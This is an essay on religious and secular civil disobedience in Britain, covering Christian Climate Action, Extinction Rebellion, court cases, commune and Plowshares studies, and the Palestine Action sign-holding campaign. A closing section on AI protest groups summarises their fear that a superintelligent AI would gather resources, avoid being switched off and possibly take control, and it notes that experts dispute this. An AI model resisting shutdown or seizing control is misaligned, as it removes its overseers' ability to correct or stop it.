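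In November 2015, on the first day of the Paris climate conference, five members of Christian Climate Action whitewashed the walls of the Department of Energy and Climate Change in London and renamed it the "Department for Extreme Climate Change" in black paint. They admitted this in court but argued they had a lawful excuse. Premier Christian News' *Christian activists defiant despite criminal damage fines* reports that supporters prayed outside while magistrates found the five guilty, and that each had to pay £340.

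CCA could bring XR very few people, but some of them had already been in prison. One of the five, Martin Newell, was a Catholic priest with a long record of breaking the law for peace. According to Ware (2021), in *Religious protesters*, he had served six months for breaking into an air force base and damaging vehicles that carried nuclear weapons. The Tablet reported that another court jailed him for 28 days because he refused to pay fines from anti-war protests.

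CCA joined XR at the start. In November 2018, police arrested Jarman, Newell and three other Christians outside Downing Street, and the same five helped to close the London bridges. Jarman then became the first XR protester to appear in court, according to Church Times' *Christians join disruptive protests in London over climate change* (2018). XR only asked groups to accept its demands, principles and values, so CCA didn't have to give up or hide its beliefs. It began calling itself the "Christians in Extinction Rebellion". It also kept trying to persuade other Christians that their faith might require them to disobey the authorities, a purpose XR didn't share.

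### Holy Week at the roadblocks

XR's first big occupation of London, in April 2019, began the day after Palm Sunday and ran through Easter, and CCA made full use of the dates. Stefan Skrimshire, a scholar of religion at the University of Leeds, spent much of the protest with the group. *Extinction Rebellion and the new visibility of religious protest*, his sympathetic paper, gives the fullest first-hand account of what CCA did.

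On the eve of the protest, Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, led a vigil outside St Paul's Cathedral. The prayers and songs came from several religions, but the vigil was mainly for believers, and Williams's presence showed hesitant churchgoers that a respectable Christian could support the rebels. Church Times' *Christian rebels join climate-action protests in London* (2019) reports that several London churches hosted XR members from outside the capital that weekend. Hosting them was the clearest help the churches gave to other protesters, and the closest to how the Montgomery churches had used their buildings.

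On the Monday, CCA members parked a lorry at Marble Arch to block traffic. Sue Parfitt, a retired Anglican priest from Bristol in her late seventies, chained herself underneath it with two other Christians so the police couldn't tow it away. Secular protesters were doing the same elsewhere. The lorry later became a solar-powered stage.

CCA's most distinctive contribution came on Maundy Thursday, when Christians remember Jesus washing his disciples' feet the night before he died. Members went round with soap, towels and buckets and washed other protesters' feet for five hours, according to Sojourners' *The Faith Leaders Involved in the Extinction Rebellion*. Many of those protesters didn't share the Christian meaning of the washing, but people who have slept in a road for several nights can appreciate clean feet whatever they believe. On Easter Sunday, members sat in the road and shared bread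 and wine, in a service mainly for themselves.

The Stations of the Cross, a devotion that follows Jesus to his execution in stages, served as both worship and protest. CCA held a climate-themed version between the Marble Arch roadblocks and ended it by sitting down to pray in a road where police vehicles were gathered. When an officer asked them to move, one of them politely asked whether he couldn't see that they were praying. Others sat down too, forming a new blockade, and the officer had to decide whether to drag people away from a service in public.

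Clergy often wore their collars, which mattered mostly to onlookers. In *How are the latest prison sentences affecting clerical activists?* (Ware, 2024), Hilary Bond, an Anglican priest, said that strangers at protests had started serious conversations about Christianity because they were surprised to see a collar there. Prayer helped people after they were arrested. Bond said she had felt completely at peace in police cells because she believed God wanted her there. Jonathan Herbert, a priest who lives at a Franciscan friary, finds a cell a good place to pray because it has no distractions. XR's grief circles could prepare people for arrest, but unlike prayer they need other people, and a prisoner is often alone.

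### The Faith Bridge

XR's plans for the October 2019 protests set aside Lambeth Bridge, one of twelve sites, for believers. A multi-faith group co-ordinated the site under the name Faith Bridge. The week's programme included baptisms, a daily Eucharist, foot-washing and possibly a wedding. Aid agencies that normally avoid illegal protests joined the prayers. In *Bridge of faith*, Hale suggested ways for supporters of CAFOD, the Catholic aid agency, to stand with the protesters "in prayer and solidarity".

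Kate Gray walked from the bridge with a group that prayed, read the Bible and carried a large Noah's Ark. Gray (2019), in *A letter from… the faith bridge*, describes blocking one road onto the roundabout by Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London home, while letting cars leave the roundabout. By that evening police had cleared the bridge and arrested Christian, Buddhist and Muslim leaders, according to Faith for the Climate's *People of faith at the heart of Extinction Rebellion protests in London*. The worship moved to Trafalgar Square for the rest of the week.

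The other religions had also taken part since April. XR Jews held a Passover meal in Parliament Square, which drew about 80 people by The Jewish Chronicle's count. They began in the middle of the road and moved to safer ground when the police intervened, joking about the Exodus. At Oxford Circus in April, the Muslim performer Sara Zaltash sang the call to prayer to a crowd of perhaps 400. She explained each phrase in terms of "oneness" and invited everyone to kiss the ground, and many did, while police made arrests around them. In Trafalgar Square in October, Jewish protesters built a succah, the temporary shelter of the autumn festival, and Buddhists meditated.

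Skrimshire returned to the subject after the October protests, which he thought were much less successful. In *The Religion of Extinction Rebellion*, he reports that Christian activists told him they had been surprised by how welcome their services were, provided they chose inclusive language. But some suspected that the Faith Bridge was a way of keeping obvious religion away from the serious action. Others felt torn between going to a service and joining a roadblock. A separate site gave believers a clear boundary and a shared focus, which Collins thinks a ritual needs, but it also made unbelievers less likely to wander into a service, as people had in April.

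Priests and bishops once recited the Book of Revelation, the Bible's vision of the end of the world, where XR's youth group was holding a die-in. The clash was accidental, but it drew criticism. Skrimshire thinks the clergy had failed to explain a difficult text to a mixed crowd. Revelation ends with a new heaven and a new earth, which may well have seemed irrelevant to young people protesting the loss of this one.

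### What the courts made of faith

On 17 October 2019, the morning of the Canning Town action, Parfitt and Newell took part in the protest that led to their first big jury trial. At Shadwell station in east London, they climbed onto the roof of a train and prayed for the planet, while Phil Kingston, a Catholic in his eighties, glued his hand to the train's side. The protest lasted 77 minutes. ITV News' *XR activists who sat on train roof in 77-minute rush-hour protest* (2022) reports that they had chosen a station above ground and posted ten other XR activists on the platform to prevent violence. Prosecutors charged them under an 1861 law with obstructing the railway, an offence that carries up to two years in prison.

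At the trial in January 2022, all three told the jury that their faith had compelled them to act, but their legal defence was secular. They argued that the Human Rights Act protected their right to protest and that a short stoppage was a proportionate response to the danger. The Supreme Court had strengthened this defence in June 2021, when it quashed the convictions of people who had blocked a road to an arms fair. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Three XR Christians ACQUITTED for Shadwell DLR action* records that both sides also gave the jury an agreed statement that climate change was a "clear and imminent threat to human civilisation". The jury unanimously acquitted all three. Newell said afterwards that he would risk prison again but was no longer sure about disrupting public transport.

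A month earlier, another jury had cleared six activists of stopping a train at Canary Wharf in April 2019. Five were CCA members, including Jarman and Kingston. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the defendants' religion influenced the verdict.

Judges became less accommodating after several CCA members joined Insulate Britain, the XR offshoot that blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better home insulation. In December 2021 a High Court judge gave Parfitt and Jarman two-month suspended sentences. Parfitt had told him that she was following a Jesus who denounced the oppressors of the poor, that his decision about her did not matter, and that she would carry on either way. *Insulate Britain group sentenced for action over housing* (Church Times, 2021) quotes her statement at length.

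Parfitt and Jarman were on trial again in January 2023 for blocking the M4. Judge Silas Reid ruled that they had no legal defence and forbade them to mention climate change, insulation or fuel poverty. The jury still unanimously acquitted them and two co-defendants after about four hours, as Independent Catholic News' *Court finds three Christian climate campaigners not guilty* reports.

Mark Coleman, an Anglican priest, went on trial that same month for sitting in a road in the City of London. The court heard character statements from his bishop, a former mayor of Rochdale and an imam, who praised his "duty to the truth". Coleman (2023) wrote from prison that he had sworn on the Bible to tell the whole truth, and that the judge had then forbidden him to say why he was in the road. The jury convicted him. According to openDemocracy, Reid asked the defendants at sentencing whether they meant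 to go on protesting and told them the answer would decide whether they went to prison. Coleman said he would break the law again and was sentenced to five weeks in prison.

Newell's faith probably counted against him in court, because it had given him a criminal record. In 2023, after a jury convicted him by ten votes to two of blocking a road at Dover, the judge said his suspended sentence reflected his many earlier convictions for protest. Newell described arrest and prison as part of being a disciple, and thought his punishment light compared with what the martyrs had suffered. Independent Catholic News' *Campaigners avoid prison for climate protest* quotes him saying he would pray for God to "call more workers to the harvest".

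In March 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that protesters charged with criminal damage could not rely on the defence that the owner would have consented if he had known the reasons for the protest, because their political or philosophical beliefs were too remote from the damage. In these cases the courts treated religion as part of the defendant's character, which a bishop could vouch for, but never as a defence. That is hard to object to, since a court that excused priests would have to decide who else's conscience deserved the same treatment.

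### Three readings of what religion contributed

Skrimshire argues that XR made room for religion because its members, facing a catastrophe they might not be able to prevent, needed forms of protest in which they could mourn and bear witness, which liturgy already provided. He cites the theologian William Cavanaugh, who compared the Eucharist to protests against torture in Chile because both keep alive the memory of people the state wants forgotten.

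In *Religion as culture of resistance*, Nita argues that religious traditions actively shape the British climate movement. She again traces much of its direct action to the Pagan road protesters, and thinks the movement was hostile to organised religion at first and only gradually warmed to the churches. She is convincing about the protest camps, but the Committee of 100 had already filled Trafalgar Square with sitting protesters in 1961, so the Pagan road protesters can't have supplied the basic method.

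In *Is Christian Climate Action motivated by religion?*, a summary of his essay for a course on social movements, CCA member Jeremy Brown gives religion less credit than either scholar does. He lists three ways in which Christianity can discourage climate protest. Some believers think the weather is up to God, some think the Bible tells them to pray for their rulers and not defy them, and some expect the world to end anyway. Jarman told him that many people in her church disagreed with what she did. He concludes that love explains CCA's actions better than religion does, and that secular rebels who hugged police officers were better than many Christians at following Christ's command to love one's enemies.

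Brown still thinks faith helped CCA's members to persevere. Jarman told him that the Christians usually stayed to the end on actions such as the train-roof protests, and that she kept going because she wanted to do the right thing, whether or not it would succeed. This evidence is one co-founder's memory, given in a telephone interview. Stuart's interviews also suggest that the attitude isn't specifically Christian, since several XR members described themselves in almost the same way without mentioning God. Brown would face the same difficulty Mashruwala had with Gora if he claimed that all love of strangers comes from God, but he sensibly leaves that question to theologians.

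### Who needed whom?

CCA gave XR more experienced lawbreakers in its first weeks, more places for out-of-town rebels to stay, and foot-washing. Margriet Bos, a Dutch CCA member, told Sojourners that there were only eight of them in November 2018 but that XR was "looking up to us". Elderly clergy also made it harder to portray the protesters as hooligans, though nobody seems to have measured whether they changed any minds.

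XR did not depend on these contributions. Even after CCA had grown, it brought at most about 150 people to a protest, far fewer than the police arrested in April 2019 alone. Its share was small in Insulate Britain too, where Church Times counted thirteen Christians among the 174 people arrested. XR had its own ceremonies, welfare work and nonviolence rules, and most of its roadblocks had no help from priests.

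XR's grief work came from Buddhism through Macy, and its methods came partly from Gandhi, the Quakers and the Black churches. This history is a better argument that XR depends on religion, but a movement can use methods inherited from believers without needing believers to carry them out, much as hospitals no longer need the religious orders that founded many of them.

CCA probably gained more from XR than it gave. De Graaf reports that CCA's mailing list grew from about 40 to more than 2,000, and its protests from ten people to 150. CCA's spokesperson credited the attention XR attracted. Bond got involved during the 2019 protests and has since been arrested half a dozen times. Nita writes that British climate protests now generally begin with nonviolence training. Newcomers could therefore learn from a much larger pool of trainers than a group of 40 could provide. XR also supplied people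 to keep order, such as the ten activists on the platform at Shadwell.

Joining XR also drew CCA into a national argument. Five Christians who paint a ministry on their own are a curiosity, but people take more notice when those Christians are part of a crowd that has shut central London. CCA gave up some independence in exchange, because outsiders who disliked XR's tactics could now hold Christians responsible for them.

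### The churches' answer

CCA's own churches were its most persistent critics. In April 2019 a Church of England spokesperson supported "any lawful, peaceful protest action", which excluded CCA's civil disobedience. That October the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, asked whose lives the protesters might be making "catastrophically more difficult". Nicholas Holtam, the Church's lead bishop on the environment until 2021, wrote that some of XR's tactics had strained relationships. Graham Norman, a police inspector and deputy chair of the Christian Police Association, told Ware that King had opposed laws that were clearly contrary to God's, whereas much British law is based on the Bible.

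Norman's objection is the most serious, because every climate protester faces the same problem. CCA's members break traffic and railway laws that no theology condemns. Newell replied that Jesus disrupted the Temple, whose business was important to devout Jews, and that the British way of life constantly disrupts people's lives abroad. He accepted that the protests hurt bystanders. When a carer at a roadblock told him that she couldn't get to work, he felt terrible and tried to give her money for the Tube.

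CCA's religious authority worked best on a religious target, the Church of England, which reportedly had £123 million invested in major fossil fuel companies in 2018. CCA hung a banner quoting the Bible from the balcony during a meeting of the General Synod, the Church's parliament. In February 2020 members set out children's coffins outside another meeting, and people knelt to lay flowers by them. In 2023 the Church's main investment bodies announced that they would sell their fossil fuel holdings. Nita counts this as a success for the vigils, but Operation Noah, a Christian charity, had also campaigned lawfully for divestment, and nobody has separated the effects of the two campaigns. Still, bishops had to take a Bible verse about the afflicted more seriously than an oil company would.

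The best recent study of Christian climate activism is *Religion, Theology and Climate Change*, the Laudato Si' Research Institute's report on a 2022–2025 project. It draws on 319 survey responses and interviews with 62 people from six organisations, including CCA, three dioceses and CAFOD. The report distinguishes climate stewards, who concentrate on greener living and church buildings, from climate prophets, who protest and demand political change, and finds both in every organisation. Many participants had learned the science first and worked out the theology afterwards, which supports Brown's doubt that doctrine comes first.

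These people were already committed to environmental work, so the results can't show what happens in an ordinary parish. The report's foreword offers a hint by citing research from Theos, a Christian think tank, which found that people who call themselves Christian are the least environmentally friendly group in Britain, although those who attend church often are greener than those who don't. CCA seems to have reached a minority of churchgoers and few congregations.

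CCA reached more people when they didn't have to risk arrest. In April 2023, CCA and several aid agencies held a service in a church at Waterloo for The Big One, XR's lawful protest. About 1,000 people filled the church and then marched to Parliament behind a former Archbishop of York. That was several times as many as CCA had ever drawn on its own.

### CCA in 2026

Longer prison sentences have tested how far faith makes people willing to suffer. After a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in July 2024, Parfitt told Ware that she looked forward to prison as a "new adventure in faith and love". She was 82, had no dependants, and had been arrested nearly 30 times. Bill White, another retired priest, had coped with two separate weeks in prison, but he feared that at his age he would not outlive a five-year sentence. He hoped he would still step forward for the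 right protest. Herbert thought injunctions and legal costs frightened people more than prison did. Parfitt's faith clearly contributes to her courage, but so does being retired, which she has in common with secular pensioners in XR.

CCA now describes itself as working "alongside" XR and other groups, and most of its recent campaigns are lawful. Members have visited 17 cathedrals to ask them to use banks that don't finance fossil fuels. The group has also joined aid agencies and denominations in a letter asking the Prime Minister to stop the Rosebank oil field.

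Trials from its more disruptive years were still going on this summer. On 3 July 2026 a jury acquitted Parfitt, now 84, by a majority verdict. She had been charged with interfering with key national infrastructure after joining a Just Stop Oil slow march across Waterloo Bridge in 2023, and could have been jailed for a year. Christian Climate Action's *Priest, 84, Acquitted of Charges Over Fossil Fuel Protest* (2026) reports that this time the judge gave each defendant 20 minutes to explain their reasons. Parfitt said afterwards that God had called her to this work in her old age.

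## Do secular movements last less long than religious ones?

Nobody seems to have counted protest movements carefully enough to say whether the religious ones last longer. The closest count is of communes, whose members live together and share work or property for the sake of an ideal. Americans founded hundreds of religious and secular communes in the nineteenth century, and historians know roughly when many of them began and ended.

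### Communes that asked a lot

Richard Sosis, an American anthropologist, compared 200 of these communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious ones were still going, against 6 per cent of the secular ones. Secular communes were up to four times as likely to dissolve in any given year, according to a summary in The Economist quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Some retellings get this wrong, such as a caption reprinted on MindBlog (2008), which gives religious communes about four times the chance of surviving each year. That can't be right, because secular communes would then have had at most a one-in-four chance of surviving any given year, and nearly all would have dissolved within three years.

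Sosis thinks the religious communes lasted because they demanded more. In *The Adaptive Value of Religious Ritual* (2004), he recalls visiting Jerusalem's Western Wall at 15 and seeing men pray in long black coats and fur hats in the summer heat. His explanation for such behaviour, the costly signalling theory, goes roughly like this:

1. A group that shares its work attracts free riders, who take the benefits and leave the work to others.
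2. Asking people whether they are committed doesn't expose free riders, because anyone can say yes.
3. A demanding rule does expose them, because following it costs a half-hearted member more than she gains by staying.
4. The people who remain have good reason to trust one another, so they co-operate more easily.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 communes, recording the rituals and restrictions each one imposed. Examples range from giving up certain foods to giving up sex or contact with the outside world (Patheos, *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, 2009). Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, as the theory predicts, but the number of requirements made no detectable difference among secular communes.

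Sosis's proposed reason is that a demanding rule only binds people who consider it sacred. A member can't easily show that a coffee ban is pointless if God is believed to have imposed it, but if a commune bans coffee to save money, someone will eventually check the accounts to see whether it does.

This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. A commune that survived for fifty years had more time to make rules and write them down for historians to find. Nearly all the secular communes failed early, so their lifespans varied little, and it would have been hard to find anything that predicted them. Some of the longest-lived religious communes, such as Amana in Iowa, were also German-speaking congregations that had emigrated together, so their members were already a community before they began living communally.

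*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) found a much smaller gap among modern communes. It traced 454 communes from a 1995 directory to see which still existed in 2000. Of the religious ones, 86 per cent had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for size, age, land ownership and several other factors. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive.

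Bader and his colleagues go too far when they conclude that earlier researchers almost invariably got the answer wrong. Missing data left only 233 communes in their main calculation, and the best estimate was still that religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of surviving that secular ones had. They also adjusted for age, and if religion had helped some communes to grow old, that adjustment would hide part of its effect. The directory left out monasteries and the Hutterites, a Christian sect that has lived communally for centuries. But their result does show that some of the apparent effect of religion may come from things any group can acquire, and the secular communes were more likely to own their land.

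Protest groups, like communes, depend on people doing hard work that also benefits those who don't help. But a commune takes over a member's home, income and often her family life, whereas most protesters go home afterwards. A protest movement may also reasonably stop once it has changed what somebody else does, while a commune is meant to keep going. And unlike giving up coffee, getting arrested has a purpose that protesters can see. That makes it easier to justify to an unbeliever, but also easier to abandon when it doesn't seem to be achieving anything.

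### Hammers in America and Sweden

The Plowshares movement is a closer match, since its members are protesters who expect to go to prison. It began in September 1980, when eight people, including the Jesuit priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles to act out the prophet Isaiah's vision of people beating their swords into ploughshares. Plowshares activists damage property, but they normally wait for the police and explain themselves in court. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations*, by Nepstad and Vinthagen, examines how activists abroad adapted the idea.

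*Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* (2008), by the American sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad, compares the movement's branches in six countries. It draws mainly on 54 surveys and 35 interviews, according to Times Higher Education. The book opens with three Dominican nuns, aged 54 to 67, who in 2002 celebrated liturgy, put on white suits labelled "Citizens Weapons Inspection Team" and went to a missile silo in Colorado. A judge later sentenced them to between two and a half and three and a half years in prison.

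The American branch survived much longer sentences than that, including some of 18 years in the 1980s, partly because of its religious beliefs. The Kings Bay Plowshares 7, who broke into a submarine base in Georgia in 2018, write in *Plowshares History* that God "has the last word", so a campaign that leaves the weapons in place hasn't necessarily failed, a view of defeat much like Gandhi's.

Nepstad's other explanations don't depend on religious belief. Many of the Americans belonged to communities such as Jonah House in Baltimore, where members shared a home and an income and looked after the children of whoever was in prison. They also held regular retreats, which maintained friendships and brought in recruits. Few secular groups have done all this. The American movement has also survived partly by staying tiny, and its recruits have grown old; the youngest of the Kings Bay seven was in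 his mid-fifties.

Per Herngren took the idea to Sweden. Nepstad's chapter *Internal Tensions and Implosion* describes how a peace exchange brought him from Gothenburg to Syracuse, New York, in 1983, not long before activists hammered on a bomber at a nearby air force base. He supported them after their arrest, joined a similar action in Florida the following year, and served time in an American prison. At home he helped build a movement that welcomed unbelievers and emphasized equality and group decision-making. The movement broke down from within, as the chapter's title suggests.

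Swedish courts were much gentler than American ones, so repression is unlikely to explain the Swedish branch's collapse. The lack of a shared creed probably contributed, because Swedish members had to argue out questions that the Americans could settle from a common tradition. But Trident Ploughshares, a secular British group founded in 1998, was still holding protest camps twenty years later. It concentrated on political results and asked members to take training, join an affinity group and sign a pledge of nonviolence. Given its survival, the way a group organises itself seems to matter at least as much as whether it is religious.

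David Meyer, a political scientist quoted on the publisher's page for Nepstad's book, says the book shows that faith, "even the faith of atheists", keeps activists going when politics turns against them. He may be right, but he stretches the word "faith" much as Mashruwala stretched "religion" to cover Gora.

### Nineteen years outside a fence

The Greenham Common women's camp is the best example of a secular protest that lasted. In the summer of 1981 about forty people, nearly all of them women, walked from Cardiff to an air base in Berkshire where the United States planned to keep nuclear cruise missiles. Four women chained themselves to the fence. When the government refused a public debate, some of the marchers stayed, and they soon decided to make the camp women-only. Women lived there until September 2000.

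The women at the camp shared many rituals but no common belief. Some were Christians, some called themselves witches, and many thought both beliefs were nonsense. On 12 December 1982, around 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence and hung baby clothes and family photographs on it. A few weeks later, 44 women climbed in before dawn and danced on the missile silos. The women also wove webs of wool across the gates, sang easily learned songs, and keened, or wailed in mourning, outside Parliament.

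Hardly anyone stayed for all nineteen years. Most women came for a weekend or a few months, and supporters around the country sent money and firewood or took a turn on the night watch so that residents could sleep. There was no membership to resign, so a woman who went home exhausted could come back the following spring. The camp had several gates, named after colours, and someone who couldn't stand the women at one gate could move to another. Bailiffs repeatedly removed the shelters, and the women put up new ones.

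The base also helped by giving the women a fixed place to meet and a visible opponent, and every missile convoy that drove out reminded them why they were there. For each blockade, XR had to find a new road and persuade people to come.

But the end date of 2000 makes the camp look more durable than it was. It had passed its peak by the mid-1980s, and a bitter quarrel in 1987 divided the groups camped at its different gates. The last cruise missiles left in March 1991, under a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. For most of the following nine years only a handful of women remained, protesting against Britain's own nuclear weapons and the fencing of common land.

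### What the dates leave out

| Movement | Religious basis | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Christian Leadership Conference | Black churches | 1957 | 1963–65 | Still exists, much smaller |
| Plowshares, United States | Mostly Catholic | 1980 | 1980s | Occasional actions, at least to 2018 |
| Christian Climate Action | Christian | 2012 | From 2019 | Active, mostly lawful |
| Committee of 100 | None | 1960 | 1961 | 1968 |
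| Clamshell Alliance | None | 1976 | 1977 | Split in 1978, then faded |
| Greenham Common camp | None | 1981 | 1982–83 | 2000 |
| Plowshares, Sweden | Mixed | Mid-1980s | Unclear | Faded by the mid-2000s |
| ACT UP New York | None | 1987 | About 1990 | Active, much smaller |
| Extinction Rebellion, Britain | None | 2018 | 2019 | Active, smaller |
| Just Stop Oil | None | 2022 | 2022–23 | 2025 |
| Sign-holding for Palestine Action | None | 2025 | September 2025 | Continuing in late 2026 |

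The three religious movements all still exist or did until recently, but eleven cases that happen to be well documented can't support a general rule. They don't include the protest groups, religious or secular, that collapsed after six months. A group can also continue for decades after it stops being important, as the Southern Christian Leadership Conference has.

A campaign can also end because it succeeds. The Montgomery bus boycott would rank near the bottom of any list by length because it won in thirteen months. Most of the secular movements peaked within a year or two of starting, but secular groups also tended to form in response to a sudden alarm, and a Christian group founded in the same month might have peaked just as early.

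### Burnout

Activists often leave long before their movement ends. In a 2015 study, Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American social justice and human rights activists who had suffered burnout. Many described damaged health, and they also blamed quarrels with fellow activists. Many had worked in what Chen and Gorski call a culture of martyrdom, where people treated exhaustion as proof of commitment and saw asking for rest as selfish. A church that honours martyrs could easily make such a culture worse.

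In *Persistent Pacifism*, Wehr and Downton (1998) instead interviewed thirty peace activists who had kept going. They asked how people became available for activism, how they managed their commitments, and whether creativity helped them continue. It is hard to tell from such interviews how many people did the same things but left. Still, both studies point to ordinary causes. People are more likely to last if they have friends in the movement, a bearable workload and lives that leave room for protest.

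Greenham's turnover suggests that a movement doesn't need to keep every member if it makes returning easy. Turnover is a worse problem for groups in which a few people do nearly everything, because those people are the most likely to burn out and the hardest to replace. Judges also give them the longest prison sentences.

### Heavier sentences

Parliament toughened the law on protest twice in two years. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 created a statutory offence of public nuisance in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, and allowed courts to jail people for obstructing a road. The Public Order Act 2023 created further offences, including interfering with key national infrastructure and "locking on", which means attaching oneself to something or someone to cause serious disruption.

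Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, was hit hardest by this. It began by blockading fuel depots in the spring of 2022. That October two of its supporters, Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker, climbed a bridge on the Dartford Crossing, east of London, and closed it for well over a day. A judge sentenced Trowland to three years and Decker to two years and seven months. The four- and five-year sentences of July 2024 were for Roger Hallam and four other organisers, who had held an online meeting to recruit people to climb gantries over the M25 motorway. The Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences in March 2025, but Hallam's only from five years to four.

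Just Stop Oil announced the end of its protests that same month and held a last march in April. It said it had won, since the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised no new licences. That claim has some merit, though Labour had adopted the policy for several reasons. The prison sentences must also have mattered, because they removed experienced organisers and made it much harder to recruit people with children or jobs.

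The American Plowshares activists carried on after sentences several times as long. Their faith and shared houses helped, but they also needed far fewer people. Half a dozen volunteers every year or two are enough to hammer on a missile, while a group that wants to close a motorway repeatedly needs a steady supply of new volunteers.

### Seven words on a piece of cardboard

The harsher laws haven't deterred everyone. Defend Our Juries grew out of the climate trials in which judges forbade defendants to explain themselves. In March 2023 Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside one of these trials with a sign telling jurors that they could acquit according to their conscience. The government's lawyers tried to prosecute her for contempt of court, but a High Court judge refused to allow it. People then held the same sign outside other courts.

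In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action under terrorism law. The group had spent five years occupying and damaging businesses that it linked to Israel's arms supply, and in June its activists broke into an air force base and damaged two planes. The ban made it a crime to invite support for the group. On the day it took effect, police arrested 29 people in Parliament Square, most for holding signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." One of those arrested was Sue Parfitt, the priest from Christian Climate Action.

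Defend Our Juries turned this into a mass campaign. Police arrested 532 people in London on 9 August 2025 and 890 on 6 September. On 11 April 2026 they arrested another 523, aged 18 to 87, in Trafalgar Square. International Business Times Australia's *Over 500 Arrested at London Palestine Action Rally* (2026) reports that the organisers hoped to overwhelm the justice system with numbers. The campaign counted about 4,200 arrests from the ban to early November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). Home Office figures in The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026) show more than 3,600 by June, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. XR's two big London protests of 2019 led to about 2,900 arrests in total.

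The sign-holders are distinct from Palestine Action, the group they support. Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026) quotes a ruling in which Chief Justice Sue Carr called the group "a covert organization which operates with secret cells". One of its activists broke a police officer's spine with a sledgehammer during a raid in 2024. Much of what the group did therefore falls outside civil disobedience, understood as an open and nonviolent act. The sign-holders announce the time and place, sit down and wait, which fits Rawls's definition as closely as any protest in Britain has for years.

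By 3 December 2026, the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on whether the ban on Palestine Action was lawful. The High Court found the ban disproportionate in February, but it stayed in force while the government appealed, and in June five Court of Appeal judges upheld it. The Supreme Court heard an appeal from Huda Ammori, who co-founded the group, on 4 and 5 November. Her lawyer argued that only three of the group's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and those only because of damage to property, and that the suffragettes had used similar or more extreme tactics. The government replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even when nobody attacks a person. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that the judges would rule later.

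A campaign without grief circles or robes, and without regular meetings for most participants, has found more people willing to be arrested than XR did. This is partly because the sign-holders, like Rosa Parks, break the law they object to. When police carry off a retired teacher for holding a piece of cardboard, onlookers can see what she is objecting to, and her protest has not made anyone miss a hospital appointment.

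The organisers also made it easy to take part. A newcomer needs a pen, some cardboard and a free afternoon. Before the September 2025 protest, the organisers said it would go ahead only if 1,000 people promised to come, so nobody had to fear being one of only a few protesters. Large marches over Gaza had been going on for nearly two years, and many people were already angry, ashamed of their government and tired of marching.

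The campaign could also draw on people who had already been trained by the climate movement and arrested by the police, such as Parfitt. Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court* names Jonathon Porritt, a former director of Friends of the Earth, among the people arrested during the November hearing. About half of those arrested in August 2025 were 60 or older, and, as in XR, being retired made it easier to risk arrest.

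The campaign has more ritual than it appears to. At the big protests in 2025, hundreds of people sat down together and wrote the same seven words on signs at the same moment, then waited in near silence while a crowd applauded each arrest. These protests have every ingredient of ritual on Collins's list, including a boundary, which the police create. The ceremony takes an afternoon, and participants don't have to believe anything beyond what is written on their signs.

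Whether it produces lasting solidarity is much less clear. The 4,200 arrests involve fewer than 4,200 people, because some have been arrested more than once, and the campaign is less than two years old. Its members have also faced more threats than punishment so far. Inviting support for a banned group carries up to 14 years in prison, but prosecutors have generally charged the sign-holders with a lesser offence that carries a maximum of six months (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *UK anti-Israel group Palestine Action wins Supreme Court appeal bid*). By mid-June 2026 they had charged more than 700 people, but no court had convicted any of them, because the cases were waiting for the appeal. If the Supreme Court upholds the ban and magistrates begin to send pensioners to prison, the campaign will need people to look after them and others to replace them at the protests.

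## What have AI protest groups built so far?

The groups that protest against advanced AI are newer than XR and far smaller than the sign-holding campaign. PauseAI, the oldest of the main ones, started in 2023. About 300 people marched through London in February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest so far. Most of these groups' protests are legal. The first of their protesters known to have gone to jail served a week in August 2026.

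### The claim they share

The protesters' main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build such a system.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers will want what they want.
3. Whatever goal it has, it will probably find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
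4. People could not reliably stop a system like that, so it might kill everyone or take control for good, without any malice towards them.

In 2026, many protesters focused on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They think RSI could take the world through the first step before anyone has solved the second.

Experts dispute the protesters' claim that AI may kill everyone. Morgan (2026) recounts that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed a letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon afterwards signed a warning that mentioned AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But she notes that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what it would look like. Some worry more about people using AI to start wars or spread disease. Others doubt that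 present methods lead to superintelligence, or expect engineers to find and fix dangerous behaviour as it appears. XR's speakers could point to a United Nations panel whose findings governments had already accepted, even if they then exaggerated them, whereas AI protesters face a dispute with distinguished scientists on both sides.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI as a chat server. The group calls for a binding international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems under control. By June 2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

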